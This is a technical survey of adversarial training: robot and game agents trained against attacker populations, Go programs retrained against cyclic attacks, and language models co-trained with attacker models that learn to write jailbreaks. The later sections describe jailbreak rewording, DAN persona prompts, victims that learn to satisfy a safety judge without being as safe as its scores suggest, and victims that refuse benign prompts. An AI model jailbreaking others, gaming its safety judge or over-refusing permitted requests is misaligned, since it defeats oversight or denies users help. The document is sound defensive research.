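Guo and colleagues designed *PATROL* for games with discrete or continuous actions and unknown transition probabilities. It uses a perturbation-based optimisation method to search for a Nash equilibrium. They claim that training converges to an equilibrium even when the value function is neither convex nor concave, and that the resulting policies therefore have a certified minimum return against any attacker. They also report that the method found equilibria more effectively than self-play and fictitious play in tests ranging from matrix games to simulated robots and StarCraft II, and that its policies performed better in ordinary games and against existing attacks.

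The claimed convergence is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound how long training may take, and the hardness results for general min-max problems make a fast guarantee for such a broad class implausible. The certificate also requires a global equilibrium, but the one that Guo and colleagues list for the test game described earlier is only local. The reported wins over existing attacks are useful evidence, but they are not a certificate against every attacker.

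The theorems for one victim carry over to a team if a central controller chooses the members' actions jointly, but not if the members randomise independently. Suppose that two robots share a reward of 1 if both lift a load and get 0 otherwise. If neither ever lifts, neither can gain by changing only its own policy, although the team would gain if both changed. Gradient domination therefore holds for each robot separately but fails for the pair. Randomising the starting state doesn't help, because the game has only one state.

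### Which guarantees cover neural networks?

The methods with explicit conditions compare as follows.

| Method | Game | Information needed | Coverage | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full best response (Liu and colleagues) | Finite | Exact gradients and best responses | Finite mismatch coefficient | Victim's exploitability, averaged over training |
| Two learning rates (Liu and colleagues) | Finite | Exact gradients | Finite mismatch coefficient | Same |
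| Two learning rates (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Finite, may end at any step | Sampled episodes | Finite mismatch coefficient | Same |
| Extragradient (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Small finite games | Exact gradients | Not established | Last policies, in simulation only |
| Minimax-Q (Littman) | Finite | Both agents' actions | Agents keep trying every pair of actions in every state | Final estimates |

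None of the guarantees in the table extends to neural policies. The policy gradient proofs require a separate set of action probabilities for each state, and gradient domination can fail without it. Daskalakis and colleagues leave even linear approximation, a far simpler case, to future work. Zhang, Hu and Başar's theorem covers continuous states, but only for linear policies in linear systems.

For neural victims, the case for timescale separation therefore rests on experiments, such as those in Kuhn poker and RoboSumo. A developer can add it to existing code by raising the attacker's learning rate or giving the attacker more updates per victim update. No theorem guarantees that the resulting victim is robust, so testing its robustness requires training a new attacker against it.

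## Training against many attackers

The strongest attack on a victim is often a random mixture of strategies, which a single attacker network may be unable to represent. A developer can build this mixture by training several attackers and drawing one at random for each episode.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an attacker controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. If the attacker picks a new direction at every step, the gusts cancel out on average. Training against a pair of attackers, one for each side, prepares the robot for a steady wind from an unknown side, which neither of the single attackers does.

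Suppose the robot chooses a lean $x$ between −1 and 1, the wind $w$ is either −1 or 1 for a whole episode, and the robot loses $(x-w)^2$. A robot that trains in only one wind leans fully into it and loses nothing, but it loses 4 if the wind comes from the other side. If a coin flip picks the wind for each episode, the expected loss is $x^2+1$. The robot then does best to stay upright ($x=0$) and lose 1 in either wind, since any other lean loses more than 1 in one of the two winds. The attacker has to randomise at this equilibrium, and a coin flip between two simple attackers is enough.

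The guard game has no such compromise between the routes. Training against the two guards with equal probability still favours a victim that always takes the same route. In such games the victim has to randomise too, and one way to do this is to store several victims as well as several attackers.

### Self-play and fictitious play

Self-play is the easiest way to get opponents, since an agent's copies improve as it does. But the copies tend to share the agent's weaknesses. The robots that Gleave and colleagues studied had trained through self-play, and new attackers still beat them.

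In fictitious play, each agent plays a best response to all of its opponent's past policies, weighted equally. In a one-step version of the guard game, the victim takes the route that the guard has watched less often, and the guard watches the route that the victim has taken more often. Each route's share of the history approaches 50%, although the agents keep switching routes.

### Policy-space response oracles

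*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several training methods differ only in how they weight the opponents.

| Weight on opponents | Method |
|---|---|
| All on the opponent now in training | Ordinary joint training |
| All on the newest stored opponent | Repeated best responses |
| Equal weight on every stored opponent | Fictitious play |
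| Equilibrium weights | Double oracle |

Their own method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), allows any choice of weights. With equilibrium weights, it works as follows:

1. Play every stored victim against every stored attacker, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table as a matrix game, which gives a probability for each stored policy.
3. Train a new victim against the stored attackers, drawing one for each episode with these probabilities. Train a new attacker against the stored victims in the same way.
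4. Store both new policies and repeat.

Step 3 is fixed-attacker training, since the stored policies don't change while the new one learns. If neither new policy improves on the table's solution, that solution is also an equilibrium of the full game. With neural networks the best responses are only approximate, so a failure to improve may mean training didn't find a better policy that exists.

In the guard game, let PSRO start with a victim that always goes right and a guard that always watches left. Assume for now that guards have no memory.

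| Round | Stored victims | Stored guards | Solution of the table | Victim's return | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Left | The only pair | 10 | Guard that watches right |
| 2 | Right | Left, right | Guard watches right | 0 | Victim that goes left |
| 3 | Right, left | Left, right | Equal weights on both sides | 5 | Guard that mixes equally at every step |
| 4 | Right, left | Left, right, mixing | Mixing guard, equal weights on the victims | 0.91 | None |

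Repeated best responses would have cycled from the third round on, because each agent would have forgotten its opponent's earlier policy. PSRO keeps both guards in the table, so the victim has to prepare for both. (Other weights on the victims also solve the last table, but a guard could exploit some of them, and PSRO would then continue.)

The final return equals the value of the game, but this victim picks its route only once per episode, so a guard with memory can still hold its return to 0.5. If PSRO could train such guards, it would then store victims that change route partway through. Four victims that cover every choice over the first two steps can guarantee 0.725, and eight that cover the first three can guarantee 0.826. The number of victims doubles with each extra step, whereas the equilibrium victim is a single policy.

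Lanctot and colleagues found a related weakness in PSRO when they tested it on Leduc poker, a six-card game. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a neural-network version of fictitious play, but NFSP's ended up lower. They think this is because NFSP learns to mix actions accurately late in a hand, while PSRO mixes only between whole policies. PSRO won more against weak fixed opponents.

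They also tested how badly jointly trained agents overfit to each other. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Agents trained by ordinary joint training lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their combined score on three maps when paired with agents from a different training run. A parallel approximation of PSRO reduced these losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. On two of the maps, the newest PSRO policy alone lost much more than the full mixture, so a developer who deploys only that policy may lose much of the benefit. The test measures overfitting rather than worst-case return, because none of the opponents had trained to exploit the agent they met.

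PSRO can require a lot of memory and computation. In rock-paper-scissors it has to store all three moves before it finds the equilibrium, and in the worst case it has to store every strategy in the game. With $K$ policies on each side, the payoff table has $K^2$ entries, and filling each one takes many episodes.

### Attacker populations for robots

Vinitsky and colleagues used a simpler method and trained one victim alongside several attackers. They chose one attacker for each episode, with equal probability, and each attacker learned only from its own episodes. The attackers added small commands to the victim's motor commands, much as in Tessler and colleagues' noisy game. They started with different random weights, but their rewards did not encourage them to behave differently. Vinitsky and colleagues expected differences to develop anyway, because when a victim overfits to one attacker,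 another can exploit the resulting weakness.

Ten victims were trained for each setting and tested with friction changed differently for different body parts. The table gives the average reward over eight such tests.

| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
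| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three attackers gave better results than training against one on every robot, although the gain on Ant was only 2%. On Hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven attackers and got the best test results with three. They kept the total amount of training the same in every case, so each attacker in a larger population trained less. They suspect that this explains why results declined with more than three attackers, but they did not test it separately.

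The last column shows domain randomization, which varies mass and friction without responding to the victim, so it offers a rare comparison with fixed-attacker training. Domain randomization did better than any attacker population on Hopper and Ant. On HalfCheetah it did much worse than training with no attacker at all, because the victim learned to do well on slippery floors at the expense of other conditions. Changing the range of friction values fixed this. The tests favoured domain randomization because they varied friction, which its victims had trained with. Still, a developer who knows which physical properties are uncertain may not need a learned attacker.

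Vinitsky and colleagues also tested victims against attackers from other training runs. Victims trained with one attacker did well against their own attacker but badly against those from other runs, while victims trained with three attackers did well against both their own and the others. But Czempin and Gleave point out that this is a weaker test than training new attackers against each victim.

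### Sampling policies instead of storing them

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, aim for a mixed equilibrium without storing a population. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the victim's network and $\omega$ those of the attacker's. Instead of looking for one best pair, they look for a distribution over each:

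$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\big[V(\theta,\omega)\big]$$

To sample from these distributions, they add random noise to each gradient step. The victim's update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta V+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise, which shrinks during training. The attacker's update has a minus sign in front of the gradient. The noise keeps the weights moving between policies instead of letting them settle on the first one where the gradient vanishes.

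Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate the benefit with $V=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, where each network is a single number. The equilibrium is $\theta=\omega=0$, with a return of 0. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=\tfrac12$, and there the victim's return is −0.25. They prove that ordinary gradient training ends on this curve if it starts with $\theta\omega$ above one half. Their calculation also implies that very small gradient steps can't reach the equilibrium from any other starting point, because they never reduce $\theta^2+\omega^2$ on the way there. In their simulations, training with noise escaped from the curve, but their theorem about the escape shows only that the expected value of $\theta\omega$ falls slightly below one half after two steps.

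They then trained eight simulated robots against an attacker that contributed 10% of each motor command. When they changed the robots' mass and friction, victims trained with noise generally did better than those trained with ordinary gradients. The noise-trained victims also did well at balancing a pole, a task on which Tessler and colleagues' training had failed.

These gains may not come from the mixed equilibrium. The method outputs one victim whose weights are a running average, so the developer doesn't deploy a mixture. In the earlier motor example, the equilibrium victim picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, but averaging the two gives 0, the worst choice available. Kamalaruban and colleagues also found that noisy training with no attacker matched or beat ordinary gradient training with one, so the noise may account for much of the robustness. Most of their tests had no attacker present,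 so they don't measure how exploitable the victims were.

### How much harder do populations make an attack?

Czempin and Gleave trained each victim in alternation with a population of $n$ opponents, then trained new attackers against it. Each opponent in the population trained for as many steps as the victim, so enlarging the population did not reduce each member's practice. The victim and its opponents together trained for $n+1$ times as many steps as the victim alone.

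For each setting, they trained five victims for 25 million steps and then trained three new attackers against each. The attackers had up to 50 million steps, twice as many as the victims.

The first experiments used a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which an agent loses a point whenever its opponent tags it. Against victims trained by self-play, the average attacker needed fewer than 15 million training steps to outscore the victim. Training victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally raised this figure, and 80 opponents nearly doubled it, although the gains became smaller as the populations grew. Training the 80 opponents took 2 billion steps in total, but added at most about 15 million steps to the training each new attacker needed.

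Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, average attacker performance declined after 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker is less stable against self-play victims, which varied widely in how well they resisted. The decline would not protect a deployed victim, because a real attacker could use its saved policy from 20 million steps.

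Populations worked better in Simple Push, the game with the 50-symbol message channel. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The second agent was the victim because an opponent can mislead it. Attackers earned almost twice the normal return against victims trained by self-play. Against a victim trained with two opponents, new attackers earned only about the normal return after training for as long as the victim had, and further training gave them a modest advantage. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents worked no better than two.

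Training against two opponents triples the cost, which many developers could afford. Czempin and Gleave think larger populations may be worthwhile if the developer limits how many games outsiders can play against the victim, since doubling the practice an attacker needs may then be enough to stop the attack.

### Retraining a Go program

The most ambitious test involves KataGo, an open-source Go program that trained by self-play and plays far better than any human. In earlier work, an attacker beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring. Amateurs can easily defend against this "cyclic attack" by capturing the group inside first.

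In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied whether retraining could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions to a small share of its training games in December 2022. The table shows how later versions did against attackers trained to beat them. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The games in the table used 4,096 visits per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play.

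| KataGo version | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% |
| May 2023 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 75% |

The developer's additions worked against known attacks. After he included positions from the attacker that had beaten the December 2023 version, that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. But the next attacker won 75% of games, and still won 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rising win rates don't mean KataGo was becoming weaker.

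Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of retraining themselves. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and a new attacker then trained against the frozen victim. Games from all earlier rounds stayed in the victim's training data, so it kept learning from every past attacker. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat all the attackers it had met. The final victim did much worse against attackers it had not met:

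| Attacker | Its training compute, relative to the victim's | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| New, from an early version of the original attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | |
| New, from the finished original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | |

More search protected the victim from the two separately trained attackers, but not from the ninth attacker in the series. The retraining also seems to have made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

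In Go, training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much computing as retraining the victim. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, but that a developer may need a very large collection of attacks to defend against the rest.

They also trained a Go program with a transformer, because KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge large rings. A cyclic attacker still won 78% of games against the transformer program at 65,536 visits. They report that ResTNet, a concurrent project that combined the two designs, was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misplayed some cyclic positions. They now mainly suspect self-play, since an agent that only plays its equal has little incentive to explore such positions.

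### What must the attackers cover?

Extra attackers help only if they exploit different weaknesses, and starting them from different weights doesn't guarantee that they will. Tseng and colleagues started each attacker from the previous one, and all nine used cyclic attacks. Human players can treat these as one strategy with one defence, but the victim had to learn each variation separately. So the number of attackers needed to train a victim depends partly on how well it generalises from one attack to the next.

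Czempin and Gleave ask whether this number grows with the number of states or with the number of high-level strategies. If it grows with the number of states, population training will be impractical for complex games, where each opponent also takes longer to train. They think strategies matter more. Results from two games fit this view. In Simple Push, agents can stand anywhere on a plane, but two opponents were enough. In Laser Tag, which has a finite grid, larger populations kept helping. Two games are too few to settle the question, and a game with few states can still need many policies. The guard game has a single state, but if guards have memory, PSRO needs more and more victims to approach the equilibrium.

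Czempin and Gleave suggest training opponents to differ from one another as much as possible, so that fewer are needed. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks. They also think PSRO might find cyclic attacks on its own and remove the weakness through training.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) tries to remove the game simulations that fill PSRO's payoff table, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of play that PSRO needs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) changes how PSRO produces policies by using language models to write them as code that people can read. A developer could then check whether two attackers use the same strategy before training against both.

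## Attacker and defender language models trained as a game

Developers train chatbots to refuse seriously harmful requests, but users can often get around a refusal by rewording the request. Researchers call such a rewording a jailbreak. A second language model, the attacker, can learn to write jailbreaks, and several groups now train it together with the chatbot it attacks, the victim.

### A game with two moves

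*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic game. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the victim writes an answer $y$, and a judge, usually a third language model, gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The victim tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it.

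The attacker usually starts from a "seed", a plain request from a dataset, and rewrites it. Some seeds are harmful and some are benign. Without the benign ones, a victim could play perfectly by refusing everything.

This is a very short Markov game. Only the attacker acts in the first state and only the victim acts in the second, after which the game ends. The order of moves matters more than the length. If the victim in the guard game could see which route the guard was watching, it would always take the other one and earn 10 against any guard, without needing to randomise. A chatbot is in the same position because it reads the prompt before it answers. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the victim's problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and that its solution doesn't depend on the attacker's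 policy.

In theory, a fixed attacker is enough to train the victim. If the attacker writes every possible prompt with positive probability, a victim that best responds to it must answer every prompt as well as possible, which makes it a best response to every other attacker too. No fixed guard in the original guard game could train the victim this well. In practice, there are far too many prompts to train on them all, and training on one prompt also changes the victim's answers to others. A learning attacker is useful because it can find the prompts on which the victim most needs training.

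This argument assumes that the victim sees everything that determines its reward. In some systems, the reward depends on whether the seed was harmful, but the victim sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a benign one into the same ambiguous prompt, and the two seeds are equally likely. If the victim earns 1 for treating the seed correctly and −1 otherwise, it averages 0 whatever it does.

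### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, first appeared in June 2025. A single model plays both attacker and victim under different instructions. In each role, it reasons privately before it writes, and the opponent sees only the final text. The seed prompts come from the WildJailbreak dataset. The attacker rewrites half of them, and the rest go to the victim unchanged.

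WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The victim gains or loses $h$ for the harmfulness of its answer and $k$ for refusing or complying appropriately:

| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful prompt** | $h+k$ | $h-k$ | $-h-k$ |
| **Benign prompt** | $h-k$ | $h+k$ | $-h+k$ |

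The attacker receives the negative of this reward, plus a bonus if its prompt matches the seed in being harmful or benign. Both roles also receive a bonus for using the right format.

The update rule, REINFORCE++, resembles PPO but has no critic. It starts from the reward $R$ and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$A_t = R-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

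where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, or word fragment, of the text. The program then rescales these values separately for each role, so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for a single model that learns from opposite rewards.

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 86% to 32%. However, the model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often another model prefers its answers to a reference model's, also fell, from 33 to 21. They therefore added supervised training on answers the original model had given to benign prompts. This raised the AlpacaEval score to 35, but 49% of attacks then succeeded.

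Some versions also refused too many benign prompts. A Llama model trained without private reasoning complied with 2% of the WildJailbreak attacks, but its compliance with benign prompts that looked suspicious fell from 98% before training to 53% after.

### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem that has four premises:

1. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker may write any prompt.
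2. The judge gives every unsafe answer −1 and every safe answer at least 0.
3. A plain refusal is always safe and earns 0.
4. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

It follows that the victim answers every prompt safely. If its answer to some prompt were unsafe, an attacker that always writes that prompt would hold the victim to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as much damage. But a victim that refuses everything would earn 0 against the equilibrium attacker, so the original victim could gain by switching, which contradicts premise 4.

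The third premise gives the victim a safe option for every prompt, but it also allows a useless victim to satisfy the theorem. If no answer to a particular harmful prompt earns more than 0, then an attacker that always writes that prompt and a victim that refuses everything are in equilibrium. The victim can't do better by answering, and the attacker can't push the victim's reward below 0 by switching prompts.

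Self-RedTeam's actual rewards prevent this, since refusing a benign prompt earns $2k$ less than answering it harmlessly. But they divide safe from unsafe answers as the second premise requires only if $h$ is larger than $k$, because otherwise a harmful answer to a benign prompt would earn 0 or more.

Liu and colleagues try to connect the theorem to their training by treating the additional rewards as limits on which policies each agent may use. One limit bars the victim from refusing benign prompts. They write that the theorem still applies verbatim, but its proof relies on a victim that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. Repairing the proof would require assuming that some permitted victim can refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones safely. Such a victim has to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, which the attacker is training to make difficult.

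Language models also choose their answers at random, so the proof bounds only the average score. Suppose a safe, helpful answer to some prompt earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns −1. A victim that answers safely two times in three averages exactly 0. If the equilibrium attacker never writes this prompt, answering it safely more often would not raise the victim's score in the game.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter standard, the subgame perfect Nash equilibrium, which requires the victim to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never writes. Every answer the victim might give then earns at least as much as a refusal, so none is unsafe. The standard also rules out a victim that refuses everything, as long as the judge scores helpful answers to benign prompts higher than refusals. It is the natural standard for a game in which the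 victim moves second. Neither theorem shows that training reaches its equilibrium.

### When the judge is wrong

In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge scores the answer as safe. Occasional random mistakes by the judge have little effect. Suppose the judge misses each harmful answer with probability $e$ and gives it a score of 1 when it does. A harmful answer then earns $2e-1$ on average, which is worse than a refusal unless the judge misses more than half of the harmful answers.

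Consistent mistakes are more serious. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, the victim earns 1 every time it gives such an answer, and at equilibrium it will do so rather than refuse. The attacker won't expose the problem, because it earns nothing for failures that the judge misses. The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how safe the victim will be.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter in practice. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to plain requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They ran the evaluation with two judges, GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard, which was also the judge in training.

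| Victim | Harmful answers according to Qwen3Guard | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The judges agreed on the original model but not on the trained ones. One would expect this if training had taught the victims to pass safety classifiers without making them as safe as their scores indicate. The two tests also used different evaluation software, which may explain some of the disagreement.

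Liu and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's gains are not specific to its judge. When they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard, 8 of 11 safety and compliance measures were better than when they used WildGuard for both. But the two safety classifiers may make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues also cite a fall in attack success from 39% to 22% when they tested the Qwen model on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to act as a persona without rules. Paulus and colleagues tested the released version and found that attack success stayed at 36%, while Wen and colleagues found a fall from 32.7% to 32.3%.

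### AdvGame: separate models and different goals

Paulus and colleagues released AdvGame in December 2025. They use separate models for the attacker and victim, because a model that writes harmful attacks when instructed to is not a safe victim. They also reject the zero-sum reward, arguing that it makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win just by confusing the victim into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. The victim would then learn little about resisting jailbreaks.

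In AdvGame, each agent has a specific goal for each kind of seed:

| Seed | Answer the victim is rewarded for | Answer the attacker is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe information on a related subject | Compliance |
| Benign | Compliance | Safe information on a related subject |

Gibberish serves neither agent. The judge also rejects attacks that change the meaning of the seed.

An equilibrium of a non-zero-sum game can leave the victim exploitable. The danger is smaller here because the victim moves second. If it answers every prompt as well as possible, it is robust whatever the attacker's goal. However, the attacker no longer searches for every kind of failure, so prompts that produce gibberish may go unnoticed.

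AdvGame's judge doesn't give scores. It compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable. The victim then learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\nu(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\nu(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the better answer, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This makes the better answer more likely than it was in the original model, relative to the worse one. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts, which the judge compares by the answers they produced. To make training steadier, a moving average of each model's recent weights generates the text.

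The victim's equilibrium policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi_\nu^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward implied by the judge's choices. AdvGame sets $\beta$ to 0.1, so a difference of 1 in reward changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An unsafe answer that the original model gave 90% of the time would still appear about 0.04% of the time. The penalty for leaving the original model therefore rules out the absolute safety of the theorems, and a user who can try thousands of times may still succeed.

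The table gives attack success rates on three sets of adversarial prompts, and the share of suspicious-looking but benign prompts that each victim answered.

| Victim | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
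| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on Qwen. On Llama, it did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and the victim refused 30% of the benign prompts, although Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight. AdvGame also had the advantage of more compute. Its training could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam's runs used four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours.

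It isn't clear how much the new reward contributed. One version of AdvGame kept the separate models and the new goals but learned from single scores, as Self-RedTeam does. On Qwen, attacks against this version succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Its HarmBench result is barely better than Self-RedTeam's, so most of AdvGame's advantage on that benchmark probably came from the pairwise judge, DPO and the moving average.

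### MAGIC: a trained attacker from the start

MAGIC, from February 2026, also uses two models. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot often refuses to write attacks, so they began with supervised training of the attacker on thousands of examples. These cover 20 ways of rewriting a request, with the reasoning behind each one.

Training then alternates between the two models, much as in RARL. Both learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison among several attempts. The victim writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

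$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers that score above the group's average become more likely. If all of them score the same, the victim learns nothing from that prompt.

The victim's reward, like Self-RedTeam's, is the sum of a term for harmlessness and a term for refusing or complying appropriately. The attacker gets the negative of that total, plus a bonus for the right format. But the refusal term depends on the seed, and the reward includes no check that the attacker kept the seed's meaning. An attacker could turn a harmful seed into a harmless question, and the victim would still lose $k$ for sensibly answering it.

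On Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, MAGIC cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 70% to 20%, compared with 44% for Self-RedTeam in the same test. The victim still answered 97% of the benign prompts that looked suspicious. Its AlpacaEval score barely changed, but the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 38 to 31. Qwen3Guard was the judge during both training and the safety evaluation, so the safety figures may be too favourable.

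### Co-training with GRPO

Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable, but Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues got stable training with a version called AdvGRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026). They first train the attacker alone, then alternate between the two models, updating each for ten steps at a time. GPT-4.1 gives each answer to a harmful request a score $a$ from 0 to 1 for how far it achieves the attacker's aim, and the victim earns $1-a$. For benign requests, the victim earns a separate score for helpfulness.

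The attacker receives $a$ and a second score for the quality of its prompt. Suppose that four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 1 for success, and 0.80, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.82 for quality. If the two scores were added directly, the differences in quality would hardly affect the total. AdvGRPO therefore divides each score by its own spread before combining them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as the victim and tried attackers of two sizes.

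| Victim | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Trained with 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker produced a safer victim, but that victim refused more benign requests. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues also claim that their victims answer more benign questions than AdvGame's on XSTest, another test of excessive refusal. But they took AdvGame's score from its paper, which used a different judge. The original Qwen model scored 82% with that judge and 96% in their own test. AdvGame's score fell about one percentage point from its starting point, while one AdvGRPO victim's score did not change and the other's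 fell two points.

They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, leaving out one component at a time. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 32% without the attacker's early training, and to 30% without separate scaling of the scores. The three runs varied by about 15 percentage points in both cases, so these averages are uncertain. A plausible explanation for the first result is that a weak attacker almost never succeeds, so all of the victim's answers earn nearly the same reward and GRPO has little to learn from. One side also overpowered the other in the guard game.

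### Does the opponent have to learn?

Three of these projects, unlike most of the robot studies, compared joint training with training against a fixed opponent. All three used the same Qwen model, but their judges differed, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Helpfulness is the AlpacaEval score for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, and the similar Arena-Hard score for AdvGame.

| System | Unchanging opponent | WildJailbreak attacks: unchanging opponent | Joint training | Helpfulness: unchanging opponent | Joint training |
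|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Prompts from a dataset | 56.6% | 48.9% | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| AdvGame | Attacker trained only to use the right format | 16.6% | 8.5% | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| MAGIC | Frozen, pre-trained attacker | 12.7% | 19.8% | 23.5 | 33.2 |

Joint training made the victim safer in the first two systems. In MAGIC, a victim trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the jointly trained victim but was less helpful. It answered 92% of the benign prompts in WildJailbreak and 81% of those in XSTest, compared with 97% and 95% for the jointly trained victim.

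A victim can always resist more attacks by refusing more requests, so neither MAGIC victim is clearly better. Another version, trained without an attacker, also complied with 12.7% of attacks but answered only half of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. The lowest attack success rate, 8%, came from a version whose attacker had no special preparation, though its victim answered 88% of those benign prompts and scored 28 on AlpacaEval. Wen and colleagues' results therefore support joint training more as a way to keep the victim helpful than as a way to make it safe.

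In AdvGame, the advantage of a learning attacker also depends on the test. Freezing the attacker raised attack success from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. Other design choices mattered more. Attack success on WildJailbreak rose to 31% when the judge scored answers one at a time, and to 50% without the moving average.

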